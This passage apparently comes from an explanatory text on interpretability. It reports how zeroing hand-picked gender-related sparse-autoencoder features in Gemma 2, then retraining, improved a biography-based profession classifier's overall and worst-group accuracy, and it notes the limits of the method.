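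Even an incomplete account can help to correct a classifier. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) examined a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies, and found many features that detect gendered pronouns and names. Yin and colleagues used a similar dataset in which gender predicted profession in the training texts but not in the test texts. They ranked the features of Gemma 2 by their influence on the prediction, picked out the gender-related ones by hand, and set them to zero. The table gives results for the 2-billion-parameter model. The "worst group" is the combination of gender and profession on which the classifier did worst.

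| Classifier | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.6 | 4.1 |
| Gender features removed | 77.5 | 50.5 |
| Gender features removed, then retrained | 95.1 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 95.1 | 91.7 |

Removing the features raised overall accuracy by about 8 points, and retraining the final classifier without them added almost 18 more. Each step raised accuracy for the worst group by more than 40 points. The original classifier had presumably relied so heavily on gender that it gave too little weight to other evidence. With retraining, the method did as well as training on balanced data, which may not be available. But it works only for cues that a person recognises in the list of features, and a cue that the autoencoder doesn't represent as a separate feature would be easy to miss.
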